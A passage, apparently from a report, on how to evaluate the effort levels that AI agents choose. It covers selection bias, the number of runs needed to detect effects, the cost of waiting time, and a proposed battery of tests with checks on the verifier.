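When each effort level is run only once, luck can look like an effect of effort. Suppose an agent has a 50 percent chance of solving any task at each of five effort levels, and a researcher runs each level once per task. If the researcher then picks the lowest level that succeeded on each task, the agent will appear to solve 97 percent of tasks, although no method of choosing a level before a single attempt could beat 50 percent. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* includes a comparison of this kind and correctly describes it as a theoretical limit.

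Repeated runs help, but detecting a small change in effort takes many of them. If an agent's run lengths typically vary by half their average, a developer needs about 100 runs in each condition for a good chance of detecting a 20 percent change. A fourfold change can be detected with a handful of runs, so testing large changes, such as halving a tolerance, is better.

The choice of tasks can determine whether extra effort appears worthwhile. Caldarella and colleagues found that reasoning raised R1-VL's accuracy on questions about diagrams only from 79.6 to 80.3 percent, but doubled it on a set of visual mathematics problems, from 26.2 to 52.8 percent. Testing only the diagram questions would suggest that reasoning is a waste. Similarly, tasks that a model solves at every effort level can reveal wasted effort but cannot show when more effort helps.

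Token counts also leave out the time people spend waiting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* found that waiting made up 58 to 98 percent of the total cost of agent tasks. Including it raised the average cost of a programming task from $1.24 to $4.62 for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest tested effort. These figures again assume that the user does nothing else while waiting, but they leave out the time tools take to run. An agent that runs several attempts at once may use more tokens and still finish sooner, so developers should report time and tokens separately.

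### A proposed test battery

Developers could combine these parts into one set of tests, such as the one proposed below. Its numbers are only a starting point.

1. **Tasks.** Write about 60 tasks whose need for work the developer knows or can calculate, and make the largest need at least 50 times the smallest. They could include files with a known share of faults, migrations with a known number of files to change, and searches where the tool recovers after a set number of failures or never does.
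2. **Conditions.** Run each task ten times as written, and ten times after each of five changes: a doubled budget, a doubled price, a halved tolerance, higher stakes, and an irrelevant addition.
3. **Baselines.** Run the same agent at fixed low and high effort, and calculate what a random mixture of the two would achieve at the same average cost.
4. **Scores.** Report overshoot, undershoot, the rate of stopping below the standard, and honest partial reports separately. Calculate regret for at least two values of a good result, and report money and waiting time.
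5. **Checks on the test itself.** Give the verifier work that is known to be right or wrong and count its mistakes. Report what share of runs it graded, and compare the recorded costs with the bill.

The first two parts require 3,600 runs, which would cost about $7,200 at $2 each, roughly the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. A developer could start with ten tasks and drop any change that produces no useful differences.

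The main weakness is that an agent could do well on tasks with a calculable answer and still misjudge an unfamiliar software fault or a piece of research. For these less predictable tasks, the developer could save copies of a run at regular intervals, have each copy submit its work so far, and ask graders who don't know when each copy stopped to score the results. This would give an estimate of stopping regret without anyone knowing in advance how much work the task needed. To avoid rewarding luck, the developer should choose the best stopping point from one set of runs and measure its value on another.
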